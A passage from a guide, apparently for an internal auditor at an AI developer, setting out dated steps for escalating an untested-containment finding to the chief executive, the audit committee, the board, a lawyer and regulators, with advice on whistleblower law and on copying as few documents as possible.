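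2. **Restate the finding in writing, the same day.** A short message to the chief executive is enough: nobody tested the containment, the charter requires notice to the committee within 24 hours, and she will send it on 6 October with any comments he or she wants to attach. This gives the chief executive a chance to correct a fact or withdraw the order. She should not soften the finding to get agreement, or call it fraud unless she has evidence of fraud.

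3. **Go to the committee chair, on 6 October.** She should telephone the chair and send the report and her record of the order to the chair, with the notice to the other members that the charter requires. If the chair is involved in the problem, another independent member will do. She should ask for a decision by a stated date, since WorldCom's audit chair at first thought it too early to tell his colleagues. She should not send the network diagrams, use a personal email account or agree to keep the finding from the rest of the committee.

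4. **Go to the full board, on 8 October, if the committee has not acted.** She should write to every director and ask them to postpone the release. If the chief executive is a director, he or she will see the message too, so it should contain nothing that she would not say to the chief executive directly. She should leave out the names of staff who spoke to her in confidence. Posting the report in a staff channel would let the company turn the dispute into one about leaks.

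5. **Take independent advice, by 11 October at the latest.** It is better to call a lawyer on the first day, and AIWI advises doing so before escalating anything serious. It cites research that people who reported internally bring over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That does not make internal reporting more dangerous than going outside, because most people report internally first. The lawyer should check which laws cover her, when her deadlines expire and what she may disclose. She should not rely on the general counsel for this, and she should not resign or sign a severance agreement before the lawyer has read it.

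6. **Go to a regulator, from 12 October.** This would still leave nine days before the release. California's attorney general is the natural choice if the developer has broken its published safety framework, and the SEC if it has misled investors. OpenAI's policy allows staff to report to the authorities without telling the company first. An outside safety group or a journalist is much riskier. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, said he knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organisations, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. He thought the law probably should not protect them, though he withheld judgment on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three.

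The auditor should copy as little as possible at every step. Under OpenAI's policy, taking documents out of the company's systems is misconduct unless the law protects it, and other developers probably have similar rules. She can often leave the report where it is and give the director or regulator its register number, date, page count and digital fingerprint, so that they can demand that exact file. If her lawyer advises her to take a copy because someone may destroy the original, she should take only the pages on the missing test and leave out the attack code and model data.
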